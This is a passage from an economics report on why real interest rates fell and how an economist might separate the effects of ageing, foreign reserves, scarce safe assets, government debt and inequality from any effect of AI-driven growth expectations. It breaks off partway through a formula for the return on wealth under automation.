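The studies use interest rates of different maturities, and the link between growth and real rates can change sign with maturity. When a central bank raises its short-term rate to fight inflation, borrowing falls and growth slows, so high real rates accompany low growth. Over ten years or more, prices and wages adjust, and faster expected growth should raise real rates. A study of short-term rates mixes the two effects and can easily produce a slope near zero, even if long-term rates respond to growth as the theory predicts.

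Measures of expected inflation also differ. Chow and colleagues criticise Borio and co-authors, as well as Lunsford and West, for forecasting inflation from its own past. In September 2023, when US inflation was 3.7% but falling fast, that method would have predicted about 3.7% for the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The resulting estimate of the real rate would have been a full point too low. Carvalho and colleagues use the same kind of forecast, following Hamilton and co-authors. Such errors mostly add noise, which makes a true link with growth harder to detect. They create a false link only if they tend to occur when growth is unusually high or low.

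The theory concerns expected growth, but growth forecasts rarely exist for the distant past, so long historical studies have to use actual growth. Investors in 1999 may have expected a lasting boom and demanded high real rates, even though the boom soon ended. Long samples also include wars in which lenders feared governments would not repay. Chow and colleagues suspect the jump in measured real rates during the Napoleonic Wars reflects this fear.

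Ageing could explain the positive slope that Chow and colleagues find between growth forecasts and real interest rates, even if expecting to be richer did not lead anyone to save less. The forecasts are for the growth of the whole economy, which slows when the workforce grows more slowly, so ageing lowers both expected growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues mention ageing but do not control for it in these regressions. They planned a sharper test, using news about patents as a source of changes in growth expectations, but had not completed it in the November 2023 version of their paper.

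Comparisons between countries may also understate the effect of a worldwide boom. A small country that expects fast growth can borrow abroad at the world interest rate, so its own rate hardly rises. In Carvalho and colleagues' model, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth raises a country's interest rate by 17 basis points in 1990 but by only 6 in 2020, as the country becomes more open to foreign capital. If AI raised expected growth everywhere, there would be no outside lenders to hold rates down.

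Chow and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to AI because it uses long maturities and actual forecasts, and it supports a modest positive link. The historical studies are a good reason not to assume a slope of 1 or 2. None of this evidence bears directly on growth of 30% a year, which lies far outside every sample.

### What an economist can subtract

The effect of ageing is well suited to being subtracted from the fall in real interest rates because ageing is slow and economists can forecast it. Most people who will be working or retired in 2045 are already alive. Economists can use a population projection made before 2022, which AI expectations cannot have influenced because AI attracted little public attention then. Auclert and colleagues' method also holds wealth at each age at its 2016 level. If workers later save less because they expect AI to make them rich, that change stays in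 the residual rather than being counted as an effect of ageing.

Ageing also makes the recent rise in r\* harder to explain. If the 1.07-point fall in Auclert and colleagues' updated estimate is spread evenly between 2016 and 2100, ageing lowered the real rate by about 0.06 points between 2020 and 2025. At the pace Carvalho and colleagues' model gives for 1990 to 2019, it lowered the rate by about 0.36 points. The survey estimate of r\* rose by one point over those five years, so other forces must have added between 1.1 and 1.4 points. If Goodhart and Pradhan are right that ageing has begun to raise rates, other forces added less than one point.

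Because investors can forecast ageing, long-term yields should already reflect most of its effect. The thirty-year yield in 2019 included the effects investors then expected from ageing by 2049. New projections seldom change those expectations much, and they do not come out on the days when companies release AI models.

Unlike adjusting for ageing, adjusting for expected growth can remove part of AI's effect on real rates. Suppose the real rate rises by one point and forecasters raise their expectation of long-run growth by half a point. If the real rate moves one-for-one with expected growth, an economist would attribute half of the rise to growth and subtract it. But if the forecasters raised their estimates because of AI, she would have subtracted part of the effect she was trying to measure, and would report that AI explained at most half a point when it could explain the whole rise.

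She can avoid part of the problem by splitting expected GDP growth into growth in the workforce and growth in output per worker. Workforce growth belongs with ageing, so she can subtract it. For output per worker, she can subtract the slowdown that happened before ChatGPT's launch and any later effects of that slowdown. With a slope between 0.2 and 1, a half-point slowdown would have lowered the real rate by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

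Any rise in expected productivity growth after that date should stay in the residual, but it may have causes other than AI, such as changes in how firms work since the pandemic. A regression of interest rates on growth cannot show why forecasters and investors became more optimistic, so she needs other evidence for that.

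## Foreign reserves, safe assets and government debt

Governments affect real interest rates by saving as well as by borrowing. In the early 2000s, foreign central banks and other official bodies held less than half a trillion dollars of US Treasury notes and bonds, about a fifth of those in public hands. By the early 2010s they held between $3.5 trillion and $4 trillion, more than half, as Ahmed and Rebucci (2022) show in *Dollar Reserves and U.S. Yields*. These purchases pushed real rates down, while heavier US government borrowing pushed them up. Hardly any of this had to do with AI, so economists looking for an AI signal should subtract both effects if they can estimate them.

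### The saving glut

In the mid-1990s most developing countries borrowed from abroad. Foreign lenders pulled out of Mexico in 1994, much of East Asia in 1997–98, and Russia, Brazil and Argentina over the next few years. Bernanke (2005), in *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit*, argued that these crises turned developing countries into lenders. South Korea and Thailand built up reserves, the foreign assets that a central bank can sell to defend its currency. China had escaped the worst of the crisis but also built up reserves, partly to stop its currency from rising and making its exports more expensive.

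A government in this position sells bonds to its own citizens and uses the proceeds to buy US Treasuries. Household savings that might have paid for a factory at home are used to finance US government borrowing instead, though no household decided to lend abroad. Oil exporters also had more to lend as oil prices rose.

Developing countries as a group went from borrowing $90 billion in 1996 to lending $326 billion in 2004. Over the same period, US borrowing from abroad rose from $120 billion to $666 billion a year. Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, attributed this to a global saving glut. Long-term real interest rates were low, which suggests that foreigners had become more willing to lend. If the cause had been Americans wanting to borrow more, they would have had to pay higher rates. Government deficits could not explain the change either, because US foreign borrowing grew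 by about $300 billion between 1996 and 2000, while the federal budget moved into surplus.

The economist John Taylor objected that there was no glut, since world saving had fallen as a share of world output between 1970 and 2004. Barsky and Easton (2021), in *The global saving glut and the fall in U.S. real interest rates*, reply that saving and investment must be equal worldwide, so both can fall if firms' desire to invest falls faster than people's desire to save rises. The real rate falls whether or not actual saving does. They also reject the common view that the glut came mainly from China. From 1997 to 2006 the largest lenders were Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. As oil rose from $25 a barrel in 2002 to $72 in 2007, the yearly surplus of the Middle East and North Africa grew from $32 billion to $259 billion.

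World currency reserves grew five-fold from 2004 to a peak of $12.03 trillion in August 2014 (The Japan Times, *World's foreign currency reserves falling after hitting peak of $12 trillion*, 2015). Much of that growth matched growth in the world economy, but reserves also almost doubled relative to world GDP in the decade to 2014, and China accounted for about 40% of the rise (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Trends in Global Foreign Currency Reserves*, 2017). China's reserves peaked at just over $4 trillion. The St. Louis Fed's *Chinese Foreign Exchange Reserves and the U.S. Economy* (2016) estimates that about 60% of them are in dollars, mostly in Treasuries, although the exact mix is secret.

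### How much the buying lowered yields

The best-known estimate comes from Francis and Veronica Warnock, who related the ten-year Treasury yield to foreign purchases over the previous twelve months, controlling for influences such as inflation and growth forecasts. An early version, published by the Federal Reserve, found that the yield in May 2005 would have been 150 basis points higher if foreigners had bought no US bonds in the previous year. The estimate includes purchases by private investors as well as central banks.

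Later studies mostly looked at official buyers alone. Ahmed and Rebucci convert the results into the effect of a $100 billion purchase:

| What the study measured | Years | Fall in yields (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's currency interventions, day by day | 2000–2004 | 66 |
| Official purchases over 12 months, relative to GDP (Warnock and Warnock, 2009) | 1984–2005 | 34 to 68 |
| Official purchases over 12 months, relative to US debt | 1994–2007 | 39 to 62 |
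| Official holdings, relative to US debt | 1980–2007 | 13 |
| Official purchases, relative to US debt | 1985–2014 | 17 |
| Ahmed and Rebucci, using the older method | 1999–2018 | 19 to 44 |
| Ahmed and Rebucci, using their own method | 1999–2018 | 100 to 140 |

The older method probably understates how much purchases immediately lower yields. High yields attract buyers, so heavy purchases often coincide with high yields, which hides part of the decline the purchases cause. A global boom also makes heavy purchases coincide with high yields, because it raises interest rates everywhere and brings exporting countries dollars that end up in their reserves.

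Ahmed and Rebucci separate the effect of official purchases on Treasury yields from the effect of yields on purchases by comparing the years before and after 2008. After the financial crisis, official purchases became more erratic and Treasury yields became steadier. When purchases vary more for reasons unrelated to yields, more of the joint movement in the two must come from purchases moving yields, and less from yields attracting buyers. The method assumes that a given purchase had the same effect in both periods, although the Fed became a huge buyer of bonds after 2008. The published version of the paper, *Dollar reserves and US yields* (Ahmed and Rebucci, 2024), checks the result against Treasury prices during Japan's currency intervention in September 2022 and finds a similar response.

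We cannot calculate from these figures how much reserves contributed to the long fall in real rates. Official holdings grew by at least $3 trillion. At the table's lowest estimate, 13 basis points per $100 billion, that would have lowered yields by 3.9 percentage points, more than the 3.5-point fall in the ten-year real yield between 1992 and 2019. At 100 basis points, the effect would have been 30 points. The effect of each purchase must therefore fade, and in Ahmed and Rebucci's own results it shrinks to the range of the older estimates within about six months. A $100 billion purchase also has a smaller effect as the market grows.

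Barsky and Easton prefer to compare long periods. The ten-year real yield averaged about 3.5% in the late 1990s and about 2% just before the financial crisis, and they think foreign lending could plausibly explain that 1.5-point fall. This is better read as an upper limit, because it attributes none of the fall to ageing, which lowered the real rate most steeply shortly after 2000 in Gagnon and colleagues' model. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, also say emerging markets' saving contributed to the global fall in real rates, but rank it below ageing and inequality.

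### When reserves stopped growing

China added $28.4 billion a month to its reserves from 2009 to 2012 but only $1.8 billion a month in 2014, according to Econbrowser's *Foreign Reserve Accumulation Tails Off*. It began selling reserves after devaluing its currency in August 2015, and the last large sales came in January 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Lower oil prices also ended most oil exporters' reserve purchases. The Council describes the resulting change in who financed America's foreign borrowing as in some ways as big as the change the financial crisis caused.

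Bernanke wrote in *Why are interest rates so low, part 3* (Brookings, 2015) that real rates should tend to rise if China relied less on exports, reserves grew more slowly and oil stayed cheap. All three happened, at least for a few years, but the ten-year real yield kept falling until the pandemic. Barsky and Easton conclude that foreign lending was probably not the main cause of the fall after 2008.

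Defenders of the saving glut explanation can make two arguments. First, other lenders took over, especially the euro area, whose yearly surplus grew by more than $300 billion between 2006 and 2013 as recessions cut investment in southern Europe. Second, interest rates may depend more on how many bonds foreign governments hold than on how many they buy each year. A central bank that stops buying still keeps its bonds off the market. On this view, ending purchases stops pushing rates down, but rates rise only once holdings shrink relative to the supply of bonds or the size of the economy.

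The second reply is convincing, but it makes the theory harder to test. It also means reserves could still be holding down real rates today, years after they stopped growing.

### Scarce safe assets

Reserve managers and banks that need collateral want assets that will hold their value in a crisis, so reserve managers rarely want shares or office buildings. *The Safe Assets Shortage Conundrum* (Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas, 2017) defines a safe asset as a simple debt instrument that people expect to keep its value during a systemic crisis. Ricardo Caballero also developed the model in which an AI boom can end with lower rates.

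Only a few rich countries, above all the United States, can produce safe assets on a large scale, because investors must trust the government's finances and its central bank. Those countries grow more slowly than the world as a whole. If demand for safe assets grows by 4% a year and supply by 2%, demand will be 47% larger than supply after twenty years at unchanged prices. The price of safe bonds therefore has to rise, which lowers their yields.

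For a while, assets that only seemed safe made up for the shortage of safe ones. American banks packaged mortgages into securities with top credit ratings, and Greece and Italy borrowed almost as cheaply as Germany. Investors lost faith in these assets during the crises of 2008 and 2010–12. Caballero and colleagues estimate that the world's stock of safe assets fell from 36.9% of world GDP in 2007 to 18.1% in 2011.

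That count depends heavily on leaving out, for 2011, all the debt of America's government-sponsored mortgage companies and the mortgage bonds they guaranteed. Together these came to 12.3% of world GDP, and the US government had taken over the two largest companies in 2008. If these assets still counted as safe, the stock would have been 30.4% of world GDP, and the fall would shrink from 19 percentage points to about 6. Safe assets did become scarcer, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

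Interest rates are a poor measure of a severe shortage of safe assets, because they cannot fall far below zero before people switch to cash. Caballero and colleagues argue that once rates reach this limit, the shortage reduces output instead. People who cannot buy the safe assets they want spend less, and incomes fall until they want fewer. Real yields may therefore have understated how scarce safe assets were during much of the 2010s.

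### The convenience yield

The convenience yield should make Treasuries pay less than other bonds, even after allowing for default risk. To look for this effect, Arvind Krishnamurthy and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the gap between the yields on top-rated corporate bonds and Treasuries with the ratio of US government debt to GDP in each year from 1919 to 2008. The gap was wide when the government had little debt and narrow when it had a lot. If the gap reflected only corporate default risk, there would be no obvious reason for it to shrink when the government issued more bonds.

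Barsky and Easton use their results to estimate the effect of foreign purchases. In 2007 federal debt was 37% of GDP, which corresponds to a gap of about 80 basis points between corporate and Treasury yields. If foreigners held half of that debt, American investors were left with only 19% of GDP, which corresponds to a gap of about 130 basis points. This implies that foreign demand lowered Treasury yields by half a percentage point relative to corporate bonds. Barsky and Easton call this a narrowing of the gap, but by their own figures the gap widened. They think the effect on Treasury yields was probably slightly less than half a point.

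Marco Del Negro and co-authors reached a much larger estimate in *Safety, Liquidity, and the Natural Rate of Interest* (2017). They modelled the slow trends in Treasury and corporate yields, inflation and surveys of expectations. If corporate yields fall less than Treasury yields over many years, the widening gap suggests that the convenience yield on Treasuries has risen. They concluded that this rise explains most of the fall in US safe real rates since the late 1990s.

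The two estimates are compatible in principle, since Barsky and Easton measure only the part due to foreign buyers, while Del Negro and co-authors include every cause, such as banks' need for collateral after the crisis. But corporate yields also compensate investors for default risk. If investors came to demand more compensation for that risk, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields would widen, and some of the widening could be mistaken for a higher convenience yield.

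### What the return on capital can show

In Gagnon and colleagues' model, ageing can account for the whole fall in the real rate since 1980, while Del Negro and co-authors attribute most of the fall since the late 1990s to the convenience yield. They cannot both be entirely right. One way to choose between them is to look at the return on capital, the profit that machines and buildings earn relative to their value.

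Suppose capital earns 6% and Treasuries yield 3%. If people save more for retirement, they buy Treasuries, shares and property, so both returns fall, perhaps to 5% and 2%. If safe assets become scarce instead, investors compete for Treasuries and the yield falls to 2%. They have no reason to pay more for a factory, which they couldn't sell quickly in a crisis, so capital still earns 6%.

The US data look more like the second case. Caballero and colleagues show that the after-tax return on American business capital stayed stable from 1980 into the 2010s. The expected return on shares fell along with the one-year Treasury yield until the early 2000s and then levelled off, while the Treasury yield kept falling.

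However, the measured return on capital can stay level while the true return falls. Suppose a firm's machines are worth $100 and earn $6 a year. If an extra machine now earns only 5%, but the firm gains enough market power to raise its prices and make another $1, the statistics still show a return of 6%. Unmeasured capital such as software and brands has a similar effect, because the statistics count its profits as a return on the machines. *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends* (Farhi and Gourio, 2018) finds that market power, unmeasured capital and higher risk premia all played a crucial part, alongside more saving and slower growth. *Rents, Technical Change, and Risk Premia* (Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas, 2017) also treats the steady return on capital as only one of several facts to explain, along with workers' falling share of income.

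Evidence also suggests that investors accept lower returns on private assets. Auclert and colleagues estimate that the average return on all US assets has fallen by about two percentage points since the 1950s, to 4.2% in 2024. They divide income by what investors pay for assets, which includes the price of companies' future profits as well as the value of their machines. Government bonds make up only about 11% of the total, so their yields would have had to drop by 18 points to cause the two-point fall alone. Most of the fall must have come from private assets, which fits ageing and other general increases in saving. The scarcity of safe assets probably explains why Treasury yields fell further than other returns after about 2000, but it cannot explain the whole decline.

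In the standard model, people who expect AI to make them rich want to hold less wealth of every kind, so yields on Treasuries and high-grade corporate bonds should rise together. If Treasury yields rise and corporate yields don't, a lower convenience yield is a more likely cause than AI expectations.

### How government debt raises rates

In the imaginary country from the earlier examples, people save 190 + 20*r* billion dollars a year and firms invest 220 − 10*r* billion, so the real rate is 1%. If the government starts to borrow $30 billion a year, the rate has to rise to 2% to raise savings and reduce investment enough to cover the borrowing. But if citizens expect higher taxes later and save an extra $30 billion to pay them, the rate stays at 1%. Economists call this second case Ricardian equivalence. Real taxpayers are unlikely to be so farsighted, and some will leave the taxes for later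 generations to pay.

A simple calculation suggests that extra government debt equal to 1% of GDP raises the return on capital by about 2.5 basis points. It assumes that a country's capital is worth three times its GDP and earns a third of national income, a return of about 11% a year before depreciation. If the extra debt displaces an equal amount of capital, the capital stock falls by a third of one per cent and the remaining capital earns slightly more. Lending from abroad or extra saving at home makes the effect smaller.

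The effect of government debt on interest rates is hard to measure directly because recessions raise debt and lower rates at the same time, so a simple comparison can suggest that borrowing makes rates fall. To avoid this problem, Laubach (2009) compared official projections of US debt and deficits five years ahead with the interest rates that bond prices implied for later years, when any current recession should be over. Each extra percentage point of GDP in projected debt was associated with rates 3 to 4 basis points higher, and each extra point in the projected deficit with rates about 25 basis points higher.

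The figure for deficits is larger because one year's deficit usually signals more to come. If a government runs a deficit one point of GDP higher for ten years while nominal GDP grows by 4% a year, its debt ends up about eight points higher. At 3 to 4 basis points per point of debt, that would raise rates by 25 to 34 basis points, close to Laubach's estimate for deficits.

| Estimate | Effect of one extra point of debt to GDP (basis points) | Interest rate |
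|---|---|---|
| Laubach (2009) | +3 to +4 | Long-term rates expected several years ahead |
| Simple displacement of capital | Up to +2.5 | Return on capital |
| Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb | About +2 | Average real rate on federal debt in the long run |
| Implied by Auclert and colleagues | About +0.6 | Average return on all US assets |
| Ferrara and Zanotti | −7 | Fed's policy rate, at given inflation and output |

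Auclert and colleagues' figure comes from their account of the years since 1950. Asset demand grew by 390% of GDP at unchanged interest rates and asset supply by 30%, and the average return fell by about two percentage points. Each point of GDP by which demand growth exceeded supply growth therefore lowered the return by about 0.6 basis points, and extra government debt worth one point of GDP should raise it by the same amount.

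### Why the estimates of debt's effect differ

The negative number in the table may reflect demand for safe bonds rather than the effect of government debt on interest rates. *Why the Federal Reserve Cuts Rates when Public Debt Rises* (Ferrara and Zanotti, 2025) finds that in the United States from 1979 to 2019, the Fed's policy rate was about 70 basis points lower for every ten-point rise in debt to GDP. Its tests found no sign that presidents were pressing the Fed to make borrowing cheaper. The paper instead attributes the pattern to times when investors want more safe bonds. The government can then borrow cheaply and does borrow more, while households cut their spending, which lowers the natural rate. In the paper's model, such changes in demand cause roughly 40% of the short-run swings in debt and in the natural rate. A study that simply compares debt with interest rates will therefore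 mix the effect of more supply with the effect of more demand, and may get the sign wrong.

Studies of news are less exposed to this problem, because Congress does not usually pass a spending bill in response to that week's demand for safe bonds. Wiegand (2025) and Gomez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (2025) use actions in Congress to measure changes in the expected deficit, and examine how Treasury yields and share prices respond. But investors often see a bill coming, so part of the response happens before the measured date. Treasury yields also respond to expected inflation and the term premium, so the results need not match the effect of debt on r\*. Christensen and Rudebusch tracked r\* itself around fiscal news and could explain only about a fifth of its rise since 2020.

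The effect of government debt also depends on which interest rate is measured. More debt makes Treasuries less scarce, which raises their yields relative to yields on other assets, so the estimated effect should be larger for Treasuries than for all assets together. This extra effect shrinks as debt grows. If we draw a smooth curve through Barsky and Easton's two values for the convenience yield, an increase in debt of one percentage point of GDP narrows the gap between corporate bond and Treasury yields by about 1.6 basis points when debt is 37% of GDP, but by only about 0.3 when debt is 100% of GDP. This rough calculation relies on two points and assumes that investors would not begin to doubt the government's ability to pay.

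Auclert and colleagues find that an ageing population could absorb US debt of 250% of GDP by 2100 without a rise in interest rates if the convenience yield, the gap between private and government returns, stayed the same. If the gap narrowed as debt rose, the limit would be 180%. In either case the government would first have to stop its debt from growing, which would take a permanent deficit cut of at least 10% of GDP.

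It seems reasonable to assume that each additional percentage point of debt-to-GDP raises r\* by 1 to 4 basis points, with the lower half of that range more likely now that debt is so high. On that basis, government debt makes the fall in real rates before 2020 harder to explain. US debt rose from 37% of GDP in 2007 to about 79% in 2019, which should have raised real rates by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Ten-year real yields fell by about two points after 2008, so other forces must have lowered them by 2.4 to 3.7 points.

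### Changes since 2020

All three forces have probably pushed real rates up since 2020, though by amounts that are hard to pin down.

| Force | Change since 2020 | Data that track it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves | About $12.7 trillion at the end of 2020 and $12.4 trillion at the end of 2024, while world GDP grew by about 30% | The International Monetary Fund's quarterly COFER database; the US Treasury's monthly figures for foreign holdings |
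| Convenience yield | Lower, by Del Negro and co-authors' estimate | Daily gap between yields on top-rated corporate bonds and Treasuries |
| Government debt | From about 79% of US GDP in 2019 to about 100% in 2025 | Congressional Budget Office figures and ten-year projections |

Reserves have stayed flat while the world economy has grown, so they have shrunk by about a quarter relative to it. Sudden sales can affect yields more than this gradual decline for a few weeks. Ahmed and Rebucci estimate that foreign governments' sales in March 2020, when the Treasury market nearly seized up, may have raised yields by about 60 basis points before the Fed's purchases offset the pressure. They also calculate that if China moved one per cent of its reserves out of dollars, ten-year yields would rise by about 20 basis points. Their evidence suggests that most of that rise should fade within months.

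The extra 21 points of US debt should have raised r\* by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, compared with a rise of about one point in the survey estimate. The timing fits less well, because most of the new debt arrived in 2020, when the economy had collapsed, the Fed was buying bonds on a vast scale and r\* was close to its lowest point. Investors may have been slow to believe that the debt would last, or may have reacted to later forecasts of large peacetime deficits. Projections of debt are therefore a better guide than its current level.

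The rise in government debt explains little of the fall in the convenience yield. On the curve through Barsky and Easton's readings, an increase in debt from 79% to 100% of GDP would narrow the gap between corporate bond and Treasury yields by only about 7 basis points. Any larger fall would have to come from weaker demand for Treasuries, perhaps because foreign governments now hold a smaller share of the market.

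An economist can subtract the effects of reserves and debt with little risk of removing an AI effect, because governments largely set both for reasons other than AI. Subtracting the convenience yield requires the same caution as subtracting expected growth, because expectations of AI could change how safe investors consider Treasuries.

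## Rising inequality

Income inequality in the United States has grown since about 1980, the period in which real rates fell. Economists who link the two argue that rich households save a larger share of their income, so a shift of income towards them raises demand for assets. Recent estimates put the resulting fall in real rates since about 1970 at between half a percentage point and one percentage point. This effect did not depend on expectations of AI. But AI could make incomes more unequal, so expectations of AI may also affect interest rates through inequality.

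### How inequality lowers the real rate

Suppose the richest tenth of people in the imaginary country earn $300 billion of its $1,000 billion income and save 34% of it. Everyone else earns $700 billion and saves 14%. At a real rate of 2%, the country saves $200 billion. If $150 billion of income then moves to the richest tenth, they save $153 billion and everyone else saves $77 billion, a total of $230 billion. Each group still saves the same share of its income, but the country now wants to save $30 billion more. The real rate therefore falls from 2% to 1%, as it did when people began to live longer.

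Inequality lowers the real rate only if people who are rich year after year save a larger share of their income than everyone else. If both groups saved the same share, moving income between them would not change total saving. A high saving rate among people who have one lucky year isn't enough, because they are smoothing consumption, saving much of the windfall to spend later. People who stay rich might save more because they value wealth for its own sake, like the capitalists in Caballero's model of an AI boom, or because they want to leave money to their children.

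### Saving rates by income and by age

*What Explains the Decline in r\*?* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021) compares rising inequality with ageing as explanations for falling real interest rates. It uses US household surveys from 1950 to 2019, each covering 2,000 to 8,000 households. The surveys record wealth but not saving, so Mian and colleagues inferred each group's saving from the growth in its wealth. For example, if a group's wealth rises from $100 billion to $115 billion, and $8 billion of the increase comes from higher asset prices and $2 billion from inheritances, the group saved $5 billion.

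People in their fifties usually earn more than people in their twenties, so a simple comparison of rich and poor would partly compare old and young. Ranking households by income only against others whose head was born in the same decade avoids this problem. Ranked this way, the top tenth saved 21% of their income between 1953 and 2019, the next 40% saved 8% and the bottom half saved 1%. Age mattered much less among people of working age. A birth cohort's saving rate was only about six percentage points higher at 45 to 54 than before 35.

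Years of unusually high income do not seem to explain why the rich save more than the poor. Saving rates were almost the same when based on what households considered their normal income, which the survey has recorded since 1995. Among 819 households that took part in both 1983 and 1989, the top tenth saved 19%, the next 40% saved 10% and the bottom half saved 2%.

The top tenth's share of income also grew within each generation. Among Americans born between 1925 and 1934, the top tenth earned 33% of the cohort's income at ages 45 to 54, compared with 47% among those born between 1965 and 1974. Multiplying each group's old saving rate by the change in its share of income gives the change in saving that the shift in income alone would have caused. The table compares 1963–82 with 1995–2019.

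| Group within each cohort | Saving rate, 1963–82 | Change in share of income (points) | Predicted change in saving (points of national income) | Actual change in saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 25.3% | +11.8 | +3.0 | +3.3 |
| Next 40% | 8.2% | −5.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Bottom 50% | 2.6% | −6.4 | −0.2 | −1.7 |

Rising income inequality should have raised private saving by 2.4% of national income. The same calculation for shifts in income between age groups, among people under 75, gives a rise of only about 0.6%. The shifts between age groups also don't fit a steady fall in rates. The share of income going to people aged 45 to 64, who save the most, fell until the mid-1990s, rose until about 2010 as the baby boomers passed through those ages, and then fell again.

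Mian and colleagues add that the top tenth's share of income statistically accounts for 74% of the variation in r\*, and the share of 45- to 64-year-olds for only 4%. This is weaker evidence than the saving rates, because the top tenth's share rose steadily after 1980 while r\* fell steadily, and any two series with steady trends will be closely correlated.

### Why total saving fell

Total private saving fell because the bottom 90% cut their saving by more than the top 10% raised theirs. The bottom half went from saving 2.6% of their income to spending 6.8% more than they earned. Guvenen (2021), in *What Explains the Decline in r∗?*, a commentary on the paper, argues that too much saving therefore cannot easily explain the fall in US rates. Gross national saving fell by 3.8 percentage points of national income between the 1970s and 1995–2019.

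Mian and colleagues reply that the total cannot settle the question, because every dollar one group saves must finance investment, a government deficit, lending abroad or another household's borrowing. US investment fell relative to income and the country borrowed more from abroad, while government deficits absorbed only part of what the rich saved, so other households had to borrow the rest. In their theory, lower interest rates raise the prices of homes and other assets, which lets poorer households borrow more.

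The fall in interest rates gives some support to this account, since rates should have risen if poorer households had simply become keener to borrow. But foreign lending and population ageing were also pushing rates down, so the fall does not prove that saving by the rich was the cause.

The effect of inequality on real rates also depends on whether households expect their income losses to last. Guvenen shows that since 1967 even the wage at the 95th percentile has grown no faster than 1.5% a year, a cautious estimate of average growth before 1973, and lower wages have grown more slowly. A household that thinks a fall in income is temporary will borrow to keep up its spending. Rich people who could buy shares instead will lend to it only at a higher rate, so this kind of inequality raises the real rate. A household that thinks the fall is permanent has less reason to borrow. Research on earnings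 since 1970 finds that nearly all the increase in inequality was lasting, which favours lower rates, but workers in the 1980s may not have known their losses would last.

Insecurity can also make people save more. In the model in *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline* (Donaldson, Kim and Mehra, 2025), this precautionary saving lowers real returns and looks like a shortage of safe assets, although their supply has not changed. If that is right, an economist who subtracts the effects of both inequality and scarce safe assets may count part of the same force twice.

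World saving fits the inequality explanation better than US saving does. It rose from 21% of world income in the 1980s to about 27% in 2019. However, as Guvenen points out, inequality was flat or falling in some countries, and the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed. Real interest rates fell almost everywhere, so American inequality can be only part of the explanation.

### Why other economists give ageing more weight

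Auclert and colleagues agree with Mian, Straub and Sufi about inequality but find a much larger effect of ageing. To measure the effect of inequality, they split Americans into 100 income groups, estimated each group's wealth per dollar of income, and calculated how total wealth would change if income moved between the groups as it has since 1970. Greater inequality raised demand for US assets by 129% of GDP and lowered the average return by 0.91 percentage points. Ageing raised asset demand by 145% of GDP. They also compare their results with three similar studies, two of which, by Rachel and Summers and by Peruffo and Platzer, estimate the effects of both inequality and ageing.

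| Study | Years | Effect of ageing (points) | Effect of inequality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel and Summers | 1971–2019 | −1.90 | −0.54 |
| Peruffo and Platzer | 1965–2015 | −0.72 | −0.96 |
| Auclert and colleagues | 1950–2024 | −1.46 | −0.91 |

The disagreement about how ageing affects interest rates comes from whether one measures yearly saving or wealth. A young couple might save $10,000 a year and own $50,000, while a retired couple saves nothing and owns $400,000. If an ageing country has one more retired couple and one fewer young one, yearly saving falls by $10,000, but the wealth people want to hold rises by $350,000. The fall in saving would tend to raise interest rates, while the rise in desired wealth would tend to lower them.

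The second approach assumes that people of each age will keep wanting as much wealth as people of that age hold now. Mian and colleagues doubt this because rising asset prices caused older Americans to hold far more wealth relative to average income in 2019 than in 1971. Saving added wealth worth 13.2% of national income a year in 1963–83 but only 9.4% in 1983–2019, while the wealth added by price gains rose from 1.6% to 8.9%. Lower interest rates cause such gains, so an economist who uses the wealth of today's retirees to explain the fall in rates may be counting a result of the fall as one of its causes.

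Auclert and colleagues get broadly similar results when they use the wealth of other years, which weakens this objection. Wealth is also the better quantity to measure over several decades, since the real rate has to balance the assets people want to hold with those available. Mian, Straub and Sufi claim less than their headline comparison suggests. They tested only whether baby boomers raised saving as they passed through middle age, and they accept that ageing probably matters more through other routes, such as slower growth.

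In 2021 they also proposed a test. If the baby boomers' saving had lowered r\*, then r\* should rise as they retire, whereas persistent inequality should keep it low. r\* has risen since, which counts against inequality as the dominant force, although heavier government borrowing was also pushing rates up.

Inequality has probably continued to pull real rates down. Auclert and colleagues estimate that its effect builds slowly, because high earners accumulate most of their wealth in middle age and later. At its average pace since 1970, this effect would have lowered the real rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, which makes the recent rise in rates slightly harder to explain.

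### How falling rates raise wealth inequality

Lower interest rates can also increase inequality, because they raise the price of assets that pay out far in the future. Suppose the richest tenth own $60 of every $100 of wealth, mostly shares and businesses with a duration of 30 years. Everyone else's assets, such as bank deposits and cars, have an average duration of 10 years. If real rates fall by one point, the wealth of the richest tenth rises by about 30% and everyone else's by about 10%. The richest tenth then own $78 out of $122, or 64%, without any new saving.

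Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues (2023), in *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates*, measured this effect for the United States. They estimated the duration of each kind of asset and combined it with survey data on what households own. Then they started a model of household saving at a real rate of 4.94%, their estimate for 1983, and fed in the actual path of rates to 2019. The top tenth's share of financial wealth rose by 7.9 percentage points in the model and by 8.3 in reality. Under other assumptions about housing and private businesses, the increase in the model ranged from 6.8 to 12.3 points.

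Falling rates probably explain somewhat less than that. When Greenwald and colleagues added the observed rise in income inequality, the model's increase grew to 12.5 points, well above the actual increase. Falling rates also explained only 57% of the rise in the top 1%'s share. Even so, a correlation between falling real rates and rising wealth inequality is little evidence that inequality lowers rates.

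She should use income inequality instead. Mian and colleagues ranked households by income and did not count rising asset prices as saving, so the same problem affects their results much less. Some of it remains, because cheap borrowing also helps business owners expand and can raise their incomes.

The two effects can reinforce each other. Higher income inequality lowers the real rate, and the lower rate then makes wealth more unequal. Younger people lose because they own few assets that gain value and must save for retirement at lower returns. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that the fall in rates cost Americans born in the 2000s more than 8% of their lifetime consumption.

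### Automation and the return on wealth

Automation can raise inequality and the return on wealth together. In the model of Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, machines take over tasks that workers used to do, so a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. Families also lose their fortunes from time to time, through bad luck or because an heir spends the money. In the simplest version with growth, the return on wealth is

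*r* = ρ + γ*g* + γ*q*α

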